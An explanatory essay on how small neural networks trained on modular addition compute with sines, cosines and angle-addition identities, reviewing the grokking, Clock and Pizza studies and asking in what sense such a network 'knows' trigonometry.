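# Does a neural network that adds by Fourier methods know trigonometry?

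## What is being asked when we ask whether the network knows trigonometry?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, which is like addition on a clock face, where the count starts over once it reaches a fixed number. The examples were pairs of numbers and their sums, with no reference to angles or triangles. Yet the researchers found that the trained network turned each number into sines and cosines and combined these using the angle-addition identities, two formulas taught in school trigonometry.

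Researchers describe what the network learned in very different terms. Nanda and colleagues write that the learned algorithm "uses discrete Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities" (a discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves). *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the same finding and adds that the algorithm "indicates an inherent comprehension of modular arithmetic within the network's architecture". Saying that a calculation uses an identity is very different from saying that whatever performs the calculation comprehends something.

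### Adding on a clock face

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces modular addition with a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. In symbols, this is 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The answer is the remainder after adding the numbers and dividing by 12. The fixed number, here 12, is called the modulus and written p. Nanda and colleagues mostly used p = 113, so 55 + 71, which is 126 in ordinary arithmetic, becomes 13.

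Two coordinates fix the position of any hour mark on the clock face: its height above the centre and its distance to the right. If the face has a radius of 1 and we measure angles clockwise from the 12, the height is the cosine of the angle and the distance to the right is its sine. (Textbooks usually start at three o'clock and go the other way round, which makes no difference here.) Each hour is 30 degrees, so eleven o'clock is at 330 degrees, with cosine 0.866 and sine −0.5. The sine is negative because eleven o'clock is to the left of the centre. Two o'clock is at 60 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.866.

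The angle-addition identities give the coordinates of a combined angle from the coordinates of its parts:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 11 + 2, the formulas give a cosine of 0.866 × 0.5 − (−0.5) × 0.866 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.5) × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.5. Those are the coordinates of one o'clock, which is the right answer. The calculation didn't need to subtract 12, because the two angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same place on the circle as 30 degrees. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the trained network likewise needs no separate rule for taking remainders, because it adds by rotating.

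The same trick works for any modulus. If we divide the circle into p equal steps, we can place the number a at a steps from the start, or at k times as many steps, where the whole number k is the frequency. The angle is then w_k a, with w_k = 2πk/p (2π radians is a full turn). With p = 113 and k = 14, the numbers 0 and 1 lie 14 steps apart instead of next to each other. This changes the order of the numbers around the circle, but adding numbers still corresponds to adding angles. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers land on the same spot unless k is a multiple of 113.

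### Inside a one-layer transformer

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. Its input has three positions, which hold a, b and an equals sign. Each number arrives as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the place reserved for that number and zeros everywhere else. In this code, 55 has no digits and is no closer to 56 than to 3, so the network starts with 113 unrelated symbols.

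*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which reported the earlier experiments that Nanda and colleagues built on, draws a consequence from this. Addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p have the same table once we rename the symbols. A network that receives only symbols cannot distinguish the two tasks. So whatever we credit the network with, the data did not include the information that the task was addition.

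The embedding is a table that replaces each one-hot input vector with a list of adjustable numbers, 128 of them in this network. These numbers can take any values, so if they trace sines and cosines, that pattern came from training. Attention then lets one position in the input draw on the others, and here it brings information about a and b together at the equals sign. The result passes to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has 512 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of what it receives and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A last set of weights turns the units' outputs into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer c, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

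The angle-addition identities contain products such as cos x cos y, and weighted sums cannot multiply two variables together. Attention and the MLP are the parts of the network that do more than form weighted sums, so if the network carries out anything like these identities, the multiplication has to happen there.

### Grokking

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but kept failing on the others, as one would expect of a lookup table, which stores separate answers with no common rule. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

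This is called grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples perfectly. Power and colleagues first reported it, and their most dramatic case took far longer. Their network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, was nearly perfect on the training examples within a thousand steps, but its accuracy on the remaining examples took close to a million steps to catch up. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team discovered grokking by accident, when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

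The name "grokking" comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understanding something so thoroughly that you become part of it. Power and colleagues had plotted the network's internal numbers and seen circles, but they did not say what procedure the network followed. The phenomenon was therefore named after understanding a year before anyone worked out what the network was computing. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the name as evidence of what the network understands, though it is not an argument against using the name.

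### What "knows" could mean

Later papers differ in how strongly they tie the network's computation to trigonometry. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) cautiously calls the computation "naturally described in Fourier space", which leaves open whether the waves are in the network or only in the best description of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a network "need not implement this formula literally"; researchers look for internal quantities that behave like the formula's ingredients. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the slightly stronger claim that the network solves the task "by embedding a trigonometric structure into its parameters". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) make the claim about much larger models in their title, *Language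 Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a label that doesn't involve trigonometry, describing networks of the same kind as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders.

Beckmann and Queloz are at the other end, with Li and colleagues. They hold that the network moves from rote memorisation to "principled understanding", by which they mean a grasp of the rule that unifies many separate facts. But those facts are the entries of the addition table, and Li and colleagues likewise speak of comprehending modular arithmetic. One could accept either view and still deny that the network knows any trigonometry, on the ground that it uses sines and cosines to add but has not learned about them.

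So "the network knows the angle-addition identities" needs taking apart. It might mean any of the following:

1. The network's outputs agree with the identities.
2. Its computation follows them.
3. Something inside it represents them.
4. It knows them tacitly, which is to say that the structure of the causes behind its performance warrants crediting it with the knowledge, whether or not it can state them.
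5. It knows them explicitly, and can state them and use them as premises in reasoning.

Agreement with trigonometry is easy to achieve. Li and colleagues write the correct answer to a modular sum as the c that makes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) as large as possible, for any k from 1 to p − 1. The correct answer has this property however one arrives at it, so every entry in a printed table of all 12,769 sums agrees with trigonometry.

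The claim that a computation follows the identities is about the steps between input and output, and the printed table has no such steps. Correct answers don't show which steps a network takes, so we have to examine its internals. Zhong and colleagues, for example, found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates, a procedure they call the Pizza algorithm. The verbs that the technical papers favour, "uses" and "implements", also refer to these intermediate steps.

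A further question is whether anything inside the network represents the trigonometric identities. A slide rule is a calculating instrument that multiplies by sliding one scale along another. It works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and lengths on the scales stand for logarithms, but no part of the instrument stands for that law. Similarly, a point on a circle inside the network might stand for the number 55 while nothing stands for the formula that governs how such points combine. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a test from recent philosophical work, on which an internal feature represents something if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. It is harder to know how to apply this test to a general law than to the coordinates of 55, because a general law holds for every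 input and so gives no contrast between cases where it is present and absent.

People often ascribe tacit knowledge to speakers who follow a grammar they could not write down. Whether we can also ascribe it to a network depends on which theory of tacit knowledge we adopt. Explicit knowledge requires more, and the one-layer network can hardly show any, because its only output is a score for each of 113 numbers. Yet someone can have explicit knowledge without meeting the other conditions. A student who can recite both identities may still work out 11 + 2 by moving a finger round the clock, and that computation does not follow the identities. The claims therefore do not form a scale on which each includes the ones before it, and evidence for one may not bear on the next.

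The sentence from Li and colleagues infers comprehension too quickly. Their evidence for comprehension is the algorithm, and their theorems concern which frequencies the neurons of a sufficiently wide network adopt. Both bear on what the computation follows. Inferring comprehension from that requires a theory of what comprehension is. Beckmann and Queloz at least offer one, in which understanding consists in apprehending how things are connected.

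Some readers will want to say that the network knows how to do trigonometry without knowing that anything in trigonometry is true. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, which people show by doing it well, from knowing that something is true. Ryle took know-how to be a disposition to act in certain ways, whereas Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is just a kind of knowing-that.

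The network may lack even know-how, though. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* discusses the philosopher David Carr's example of a dancer who performs a piece of his own making, and whose movements happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. He is able to perform the poem in semaphore, but he does not know how to, and he would be baffled if someone asked him to do it. According to the paper, this is because nothing reliably links his ability to the occasions that call for it. An observer who reads semaphore sees a poem in the dance, much as a researcher who reads Fourier transforms sees trigonometry in the weights. The comparison is imperfect, since the network's sines and cosines are there because they help it add correctly, not by coincidence. But anyone who claims that the network knows how to do trigonometry, and not just how to add, has to say which occasions call for trigonometry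 and what links the network's ability to them.

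## What does the trained network compute?

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure they found Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues later nicknamed it the Clock, to distinguish it from another procedure they called the Pizza. In outline, the network finds the point for the sum on each of several circles, then scores each candidate answer by how close its points on those circles are to the points for the sum.

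### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

First, the embedding provides the cosine and sine of w_k a and w_k b for each of a handful of frequencies k. The network looks these values up in the embedding table, which was learned during training, rather than calculating them.

For each frequency, the network then multiplies the cosine and the sine for a by both the cosine and the sine for b, which gives four products. By the angle-addition identities, the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines is cos(w_k(a + b)), and the two mixed products add up to sin(w_k(a + b)). These are the coordinates of the sum on the circle, which the network still has to turn into a number.

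It does this by giving every candidate c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which takes the cosine identity a second time, in its version for differences:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

This formula also contains products, but a weighted sum is enough to compute it because c is not an input. For any given candidate c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers that can be stored in the output weights. If c is the right answer, the angle inside the cosine on the left is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, and every other c scores less. The network then adds up each candidate's scores over all the frequencies it uses to get that candidate's logit.

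### Working out 3 + 5 modulo 7

With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give the sum

a cosine of (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62

and a sine of (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78.

Those are the coordinates of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1, and 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. To score a wrong candidate, such as 4, we take its coordinates (−0.901 and −0.434) and compute 0.62 × (−0.901) + 0.78 × (−0.434), which is −0.90.

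The table below shows the scores from this calculation for every candidate at frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would repeat these scores, because k and 7 − k give the same cosines.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
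| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |

Each wrong candidate does fairly well at one frequency and badly at the other two. Only the right answer does well at all three.

The wrong totals are equal for every odd prime p. He and colleagues note that summing over all (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and −1/2 everywhere else. For a wrong candidate, the angles for k from 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines sum to zero. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other terms sum to −1. Those terms come in equal pairs, and the sum over distinct frequencies includes one from each pair, which gives −1/2.

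With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five waves cancel less evenly at wrong answers than all 56 would, but a single frequency would do much worse. At frequency 14 alone, a candidate eight places away from the right answer scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. Adding all five waves with equal weight gives that candidate about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

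### Evidence from inside the network

So far this is a hypothesis about what one trained network does. Nanda and colleagues checked it against the network's weights, its internal activity and its behaviour when damaged. The network's attention is split among four units called heads, and its MLP has 512 units called neurons.

The researchers began with the embedding. Written as a sum of waves, it could have contained any mixture of the 56 frequencies, but only six had an appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. They also examined the grid of weights leading from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the algorithm is right, these weights should respond to just ten patterns of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. The researchers rebuilt the grid from ten such patterns, and the part they failed to reproduce had less than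 0.55 per cent of the grid's overall size.

They then measured the neurons' output along each of the ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were the product of the inputs' cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of their sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. The match is exact to the first decimal at frequency 41 (44.8 and 44.8) and worst at frequency 52 (60.5 and 65.5). The coefficients for the sine match at every key frequency, but this is weaker evidence. Swapping a and b turns sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b) into cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b), so any network that treats its two inputs alike must weight these products equally, whereas nothing similar forces the coefficients for the cosine to agree.

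The two terms for frequency 14 together equal 44.1 cos(w_14(a + b)) + 0.5 cos(w_14(a − b)). The second part is the error from the mismatch, a small wave that depends on the difference between the inputs. A pure cosine or sine of w_k(a + b) accounts for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation along each direction.

Individual neurons fit the account less closely. Nanda and colleagues tried to describe each one with a formula made only of sines and cosines at a single key frequency and products of two of these. Such a formula explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons, but not for the other 79. The 433 neurons also affect the logits mainly through the frequency they are tuned to. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

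A good fit could still describe something that the network's answers don't depend on, so Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. They measured the effects by the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Guessing evenly among 113 possible answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

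| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) terms in the neurons' activity | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing. Keeping only the terms in the neurons' activity that the identities require reduces the loss by 77 per cent. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits raises the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency does not.

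The 77 per cent reduction in loss is small in absolute terms, because the original loss was already minute and the network was already answering correctly. The result matters because discarding so much did not harm performance. The tidied-up algorithm is also slightly better at modular addition than the network, so it idealises the network rather than describing it exactly.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the network's answers come from a lookup table, but weaker evidence for the multiplication. The ablations show that the logits depend on cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), but a network that computed those quantities another way, such as by the Pizza algorithm, might pass several of the same tests.

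Other training runs gave similar results. Four more networks, which started from different random weights, each used three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one, 40, 44 and 53 in another). Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the share of pairs used for training and the number of layers. Every network they trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training, used some variation of the algorithm if it learned to handle unseen pairs. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, the cosines fitted the logits less well. With a fifth of the neurons off at a time, the cosines explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variation in the logits, although the networks still got about 99.6 per cent of sums right.

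### How the algorithm forms during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they looked for them earlier in its training with two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only these key frequencies remain in the logits, so it shows how well the Fourier algorithm would do alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network would do without the algorithm.

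For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was getting the training pairs right without the key frequencies, so the researchers call this phase memorization.

Circuit formation followed, from epoch 1,400 to about 9,400. The training loss stayed low and the loss on unseen pairs stayed high, but the excluded loss rose, which means that the network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on the key frequencies. The restricted loss and the total size of the weights began to fall.

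In the cleanup phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The sudden drop in loss on unseen pairs came only in this phase. Grokking therefore looks abrupt, although the mechanism behind it built up gradually. For a time the network contained most of a general method while still failing on unseen sums, which makes it harder to say when it gained its knowledge.

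Nanda and colleagues explain the transition by how much weight each solution needs. A memorised solution needs more weight the more pairs it covers, while the Fourier algorithm needs the same amount for any number of pairs. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the algorithm once there are enough pairs. In line with this, their networks did not grok without weight decay or a substitute, and the delay disappeared when they trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs. They present the full explanation as speculation, and their experiments support its parts better than the whole.

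He and colleagues divide the process differently. They trained a simpler network on three quarters of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorization, its weights already showed a rough version of the Fourier pattern, mixed with other frequencies that weight decay later pruned. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the network was not yet using its final frequencies at the corresponding stage. The networks and the amounts of data differ too much to say that either account is wrong, but the boundary between memorizing and computing may be sharper in some networks than in others.

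Test accuracy can also be misleading. Their network reached about 70 per cent on unseen pairs while it was still only memorising, because its design makes it treat 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same input. It failed completely on pairs it had not trained on in either order.

### How neurons come to multiply

The neurons replace negative sums with zero, a rule called ReLU, which looks nothing like multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the 2023 analysis described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the MLP computes one from the other.

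Some of the multiplying happens earlier, in attention. Each attention head divides its weight between a and b, and Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a is roughly one half plus a term that varies as a wave in a and b. The head multiplies this share by the information it copies from a, which also consists of waves, so the result contains products of sines and cosines. Only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The effects of the other two largely cancel, and what remains amplifies the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mainly from the neurons.

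A neuron could supply a product if it squared its input instead of applying ReLU. Squaring the sum u + v would give u² + 2uv + v², which contains the product uv along with two unwanted terms. ReLU does something similar, because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and |x|, like x², is the same for x and −x.

He and colleagues tested whether this part of ReLU is the one that matters. Their network, which has no attention, adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second and passes the result through 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on all 529 pairs modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4 per cent, the same as guessing, with x or x³, which change sign when x does.

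That leaves the unwanted terms, and the way neurons combine takes care of them. In the trained network, each neuron's input weights trace a cosine wave at one frequency, shifted along by some angle φ, its phase. The neuron's output weights trace a wave of the same frequency with twice the shift, 2φ. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) × [cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

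The first term in the square brackets is the score from the Fourier multiplication algorithm. It doesn't contain φ, because the doubled shift in the output weights cancels the shift that squaring produces. The other two terms are noise and vary with φ. If the neurons at a given frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, the noise adds up to zero while the first term accumulates. Three neurons that square their input are enough if their phases are 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Doubling these phases gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and quadrupling them gives the same three directions in another order, so both noise terms cancel. ReLU produces further unwanted terms and needs more neurons. He and colleagues found that the phases in their network were close to uniform.

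They describe this as majority voting among noisy neurons, but averaging over phases cannot remove the factor cos²(w_k(a − b)/2), because it does not depend on φ. For squaring neurons that cover every frequency equally, this factor adds smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. He and colleagues work through 3 + 7 modulo 23, where the correct answer, 10, scores 10.5, the candidates 6 and 14 score 4.75 each, and all the others score −1. By the same formula, 3 + 5 modulo 7 gives 2.5 for the correct answer, 0.75 for 3 and for 6, and −1 for the rest. The correct answer still scores highest, but these scores differ from those in the table above. A dependence on a − b also separates the Pizza from the Clock.

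The phase doubles exactly because both inputs pass through the same weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a network with separate weights, and so separate phases, for a and b. If these phases are random and the output phase is their sum, the probability that the ReLU neurons give the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This proves that the arrangement is sufficient, but it doesn't prove that training will find it.

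Training might find this computation through a process that He and colleagues compare to a lottery. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. A frequency's growth depends on its initial size and on how closely its output phase already matches double its input phase. Growth and alignment reinforce each other until one frequency dominates, which would explain why the key frequencies differ from run to run. But the proofs assume small initial weights and mostly cover neurons that square their input. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency, so the pattern does not follow from the task alone.

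Yip and colleagues give an explanation for ReLU itself. They studied transformers that run the Pizza algorithm, with attention fixed so that a and b always count equally, and again found output phases almost exactly double the input phases. Imagine infinitely many neurons at one frequency, with every phase represented. Their combined output is then an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where φ runs over a full circle.

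A real network has finitely many neurons, and each acts like one thin rectangle in a sum that estimates the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the phases at one frequency were on average about three degrees apart, and the estimate was off by only 3 to 5 per cent.

Together, these two results show how neurons that cannot multiply can combine to produce what multiplication would. But both come from networks in which attention does no multiplying, while in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, two attention heads form some of the products before the neurons receive any input. For that transformer, the claim that the network turns separate waves in a and b into a wave in a + b is supported by measured fits rather than by a derivation like the ones above.

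## Is trigonometry the right description of the computation?

*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways to work out what time it is five hours after 9: counting up an hour at a time, adding the numbers and subtracting 12, remembering the answer, or picturing the hour hand turning. Only the last involves angles, but all four give answers that agree with the angle-addition identities. Before we call a network's computation trigonometry, we need to know how much of that trigonometry would appear in any system that adds correctly.

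### What any correct adder satisfies

An ideal adder would give the right answer a score of 1 and every other candidate a score of 0. We can build those scores from the sums for 3 + 5 modulo 7. Adding the waves at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gave a total of 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. If we double each total, add 1 and divide by 7, the right answer gets 1 and the wrong ones get 0. For any odd prime p,

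ideal score of c = (1/p) × [1 + 2 × the sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) for k from 1 to (p − 1)/2].

A lookup table can store a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for everything else. Its outputs are then exactly a sum of cosines, each of which can be expanded with the angle-addition identities. Anyone who saw only the outputs and wrote them as waves would find the formula of the Fourier multiplication algorithm, with every frequency at equal strength.

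Finding waves inside a network is also weak evidence that trigonometry is the right description of its computation. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so every embedding table can be described in sines and cosines, even a table of random numbers. The one-hot code that the network receives contains all the frequencies equally, yet a trained network uses only a few of them, and this needs explaining. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on addition modulo 97 had 98.5 per cent of its embedding's energy (the total of the squared wave sizes) in five frequencies, one of which was a constant. In networks without attention, the share was about 75 per cent. A one-hot code would have about a tenth of its energy in any five frequencies.

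Some networks use every frequency, though. The network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 used all 11. In such networks, the evidence for a trigonometric description has to come from individual neurons. A neuron that responded to only one number would contain every frequency equally, but each of the 512 neurons in their network was tuned to a single frequency.

Intermediate quantities also provide evidence for the trigonometric description. Nanda and colleagues' network produces waves in a + b partway through, and its answer depends on them, whereas a lookup table goes straight from the inputs to the answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes something similar in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that learned modular addition from pictures. At one stage of the computation, separate waves in a and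 b weaken, and products such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) become dominant.

The study then repeats a check that Nanda and colleagues devised, which tests whether the products occur in the proportions that the identities require. Because the identity for cos(w_k(a + b)) is true, any quantity that varies as that wave will have the right proportions when we expand it, however it was produced. Passing the check therefore shows that the network has combined its inputs into something that depends on their sum, but not that it multiplied cosines to do so.

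### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues found a way for a network to do modular addition without multiplying. They trained two transformers to add a and b modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had fixed attention, so it could only add the information about a and b together with constant weights. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the network with fixed attention then took the midpoint between the points for a and b.

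On a clock face, eleven and two add up to one o'clock, which is at 30 degrees. The midpoint between eleven and two is at 15 degrees, 0.707 of the way from the centre to the rim. Ten and three also add up to one o'clock, and their midpoint is also at 15 degrees, but only 0.259 of the way out. Nine and four add up to one o'clock too, but their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. All these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. If we assign each midpoint to the nearest line, the clock face divides into slices, which give Pizza its name.

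The mathematics behind this is a pair of school formulas called the sum-to-product identities:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

The sum-to-product identities follow from the angle-addition identities. If s is half the sum of x and y, and d is half their difference, then x = s + d and y = s − d. When we expand cos(s + d) and cos(s − d) and add the results, the sine terms cancel, so cos x + cos y = 2 cos s cos d.

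The midpoint therefore has an angle of w_k(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. If the cosine is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle removes this difference because it turns a half turn into a full turn. The network can double the angle using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues' example uses the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, this gives approximately |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b)), and the same calculation with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The circuit they found in a trained network was a more complicated version of this.

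The resulting scores for a candidate c at one frequency are

Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, nine and three make twelve and eight and two make ten, but both pairs have the same midpoint. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some pairs are nearly opposite, and a single circle handles those badly.

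Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell their two networks apart. They measured how an answer's score changes when the point for a moves slightly, and did the same for b. In the Pizza, only the midpoint matters, so the two changes should be identical. In the Clock, the coordinates are multiplied together, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity between the changes was 99.4 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33.4 per cent in the other.

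They also measured how much the score of the right answer depends on a − b, on a scale where 0 means completely and values near 1 mean hardly at all. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

The most telling test in "The Clock and the Pizza" reduced each network's embedding to a single circle. The network with fixed attention then got every sum wrong at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, and its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits, against about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on a − b. With three circles, that network got every sum right, while the fixed-attention network reached 91.4 per cent.

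Networks with intermediate attention settings usually learned one algorithm or the other, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. But some fitted neither, and their embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later, and nothing so far shows that trigonometry describes them.

A network can compute its answers the Pizza way and still produce final scores (logits) that fit the Clock formula better. In the networks with fixed attention that Yip and colleagues examined, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. The Clock formula fits better because each neuron also carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency. This wave helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weak. For the part of the logits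 that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula 85 per cent.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Two years later, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that Zhong and colleagues' two networks compute the same way after all. They examined the neurons' inputs to ReLU, analyzing all neurons with the same frequency as a group.

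Their theory assumes that each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. If both waves have the same phase, the group's input depends on only two numbers, cos w_k a + cos w_k b and sin w_k a + sin w_k b. These are the coordinates of a point that is twice the Pizza's midpoint, and the points for all pairs of inputs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group receives the positions of a and b on two separate circles, which together correspond to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened image of the torus, so they treat the two shapes as one family. The Clock would require the neurons to receive a point on the circle for a + b. That can't happen under these assumptions, and they conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

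To test this, they downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the input to a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks. A torus appeared when the network received a and b side by side instead of added together.

The theorem adds little evidence against the Clock, because it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already rules out any multiplication of the two before the neurons. The measurements matter more, and they are a serious problem for the claim that attention does the multiplying in Zhong and colleagues' Clock network. But they don't overturn the earlier findings that this network's accuracy on a single circle didn't depend on a − b and that the Pizza network's did, since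 two networks can give their neurons inputs of the same form and process them differently afterwards. The theorem's assumption also can't hold exactly in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where two attention heads formed products before the neurons' input, at two of the five key frequencies.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are broadly right, most of these networks begin by adding two points, a step that the sum-to-product identity describes. The angle-addition identities would still be true of the output, but they would not be the steps the network uses to compute it.

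### Matrices, areas and remainders

Other researchers have described the computation using different parts of mathematics. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, treat it as multiplying matrices. A turn through an angle x corresponds to a two-by-two grid of numbers:

| | |
|---|---|
| cos x | −sin x |
| sin x | cos x |

Multiplying this grid by the one for y gives cos x cos y − sin x sin y in the top left corner and sin x cos y + cos x sin y in the bottom left. These are the angle-addition formulas for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which amount to the fact that turning through x and then through y is the same as turning through x + y.

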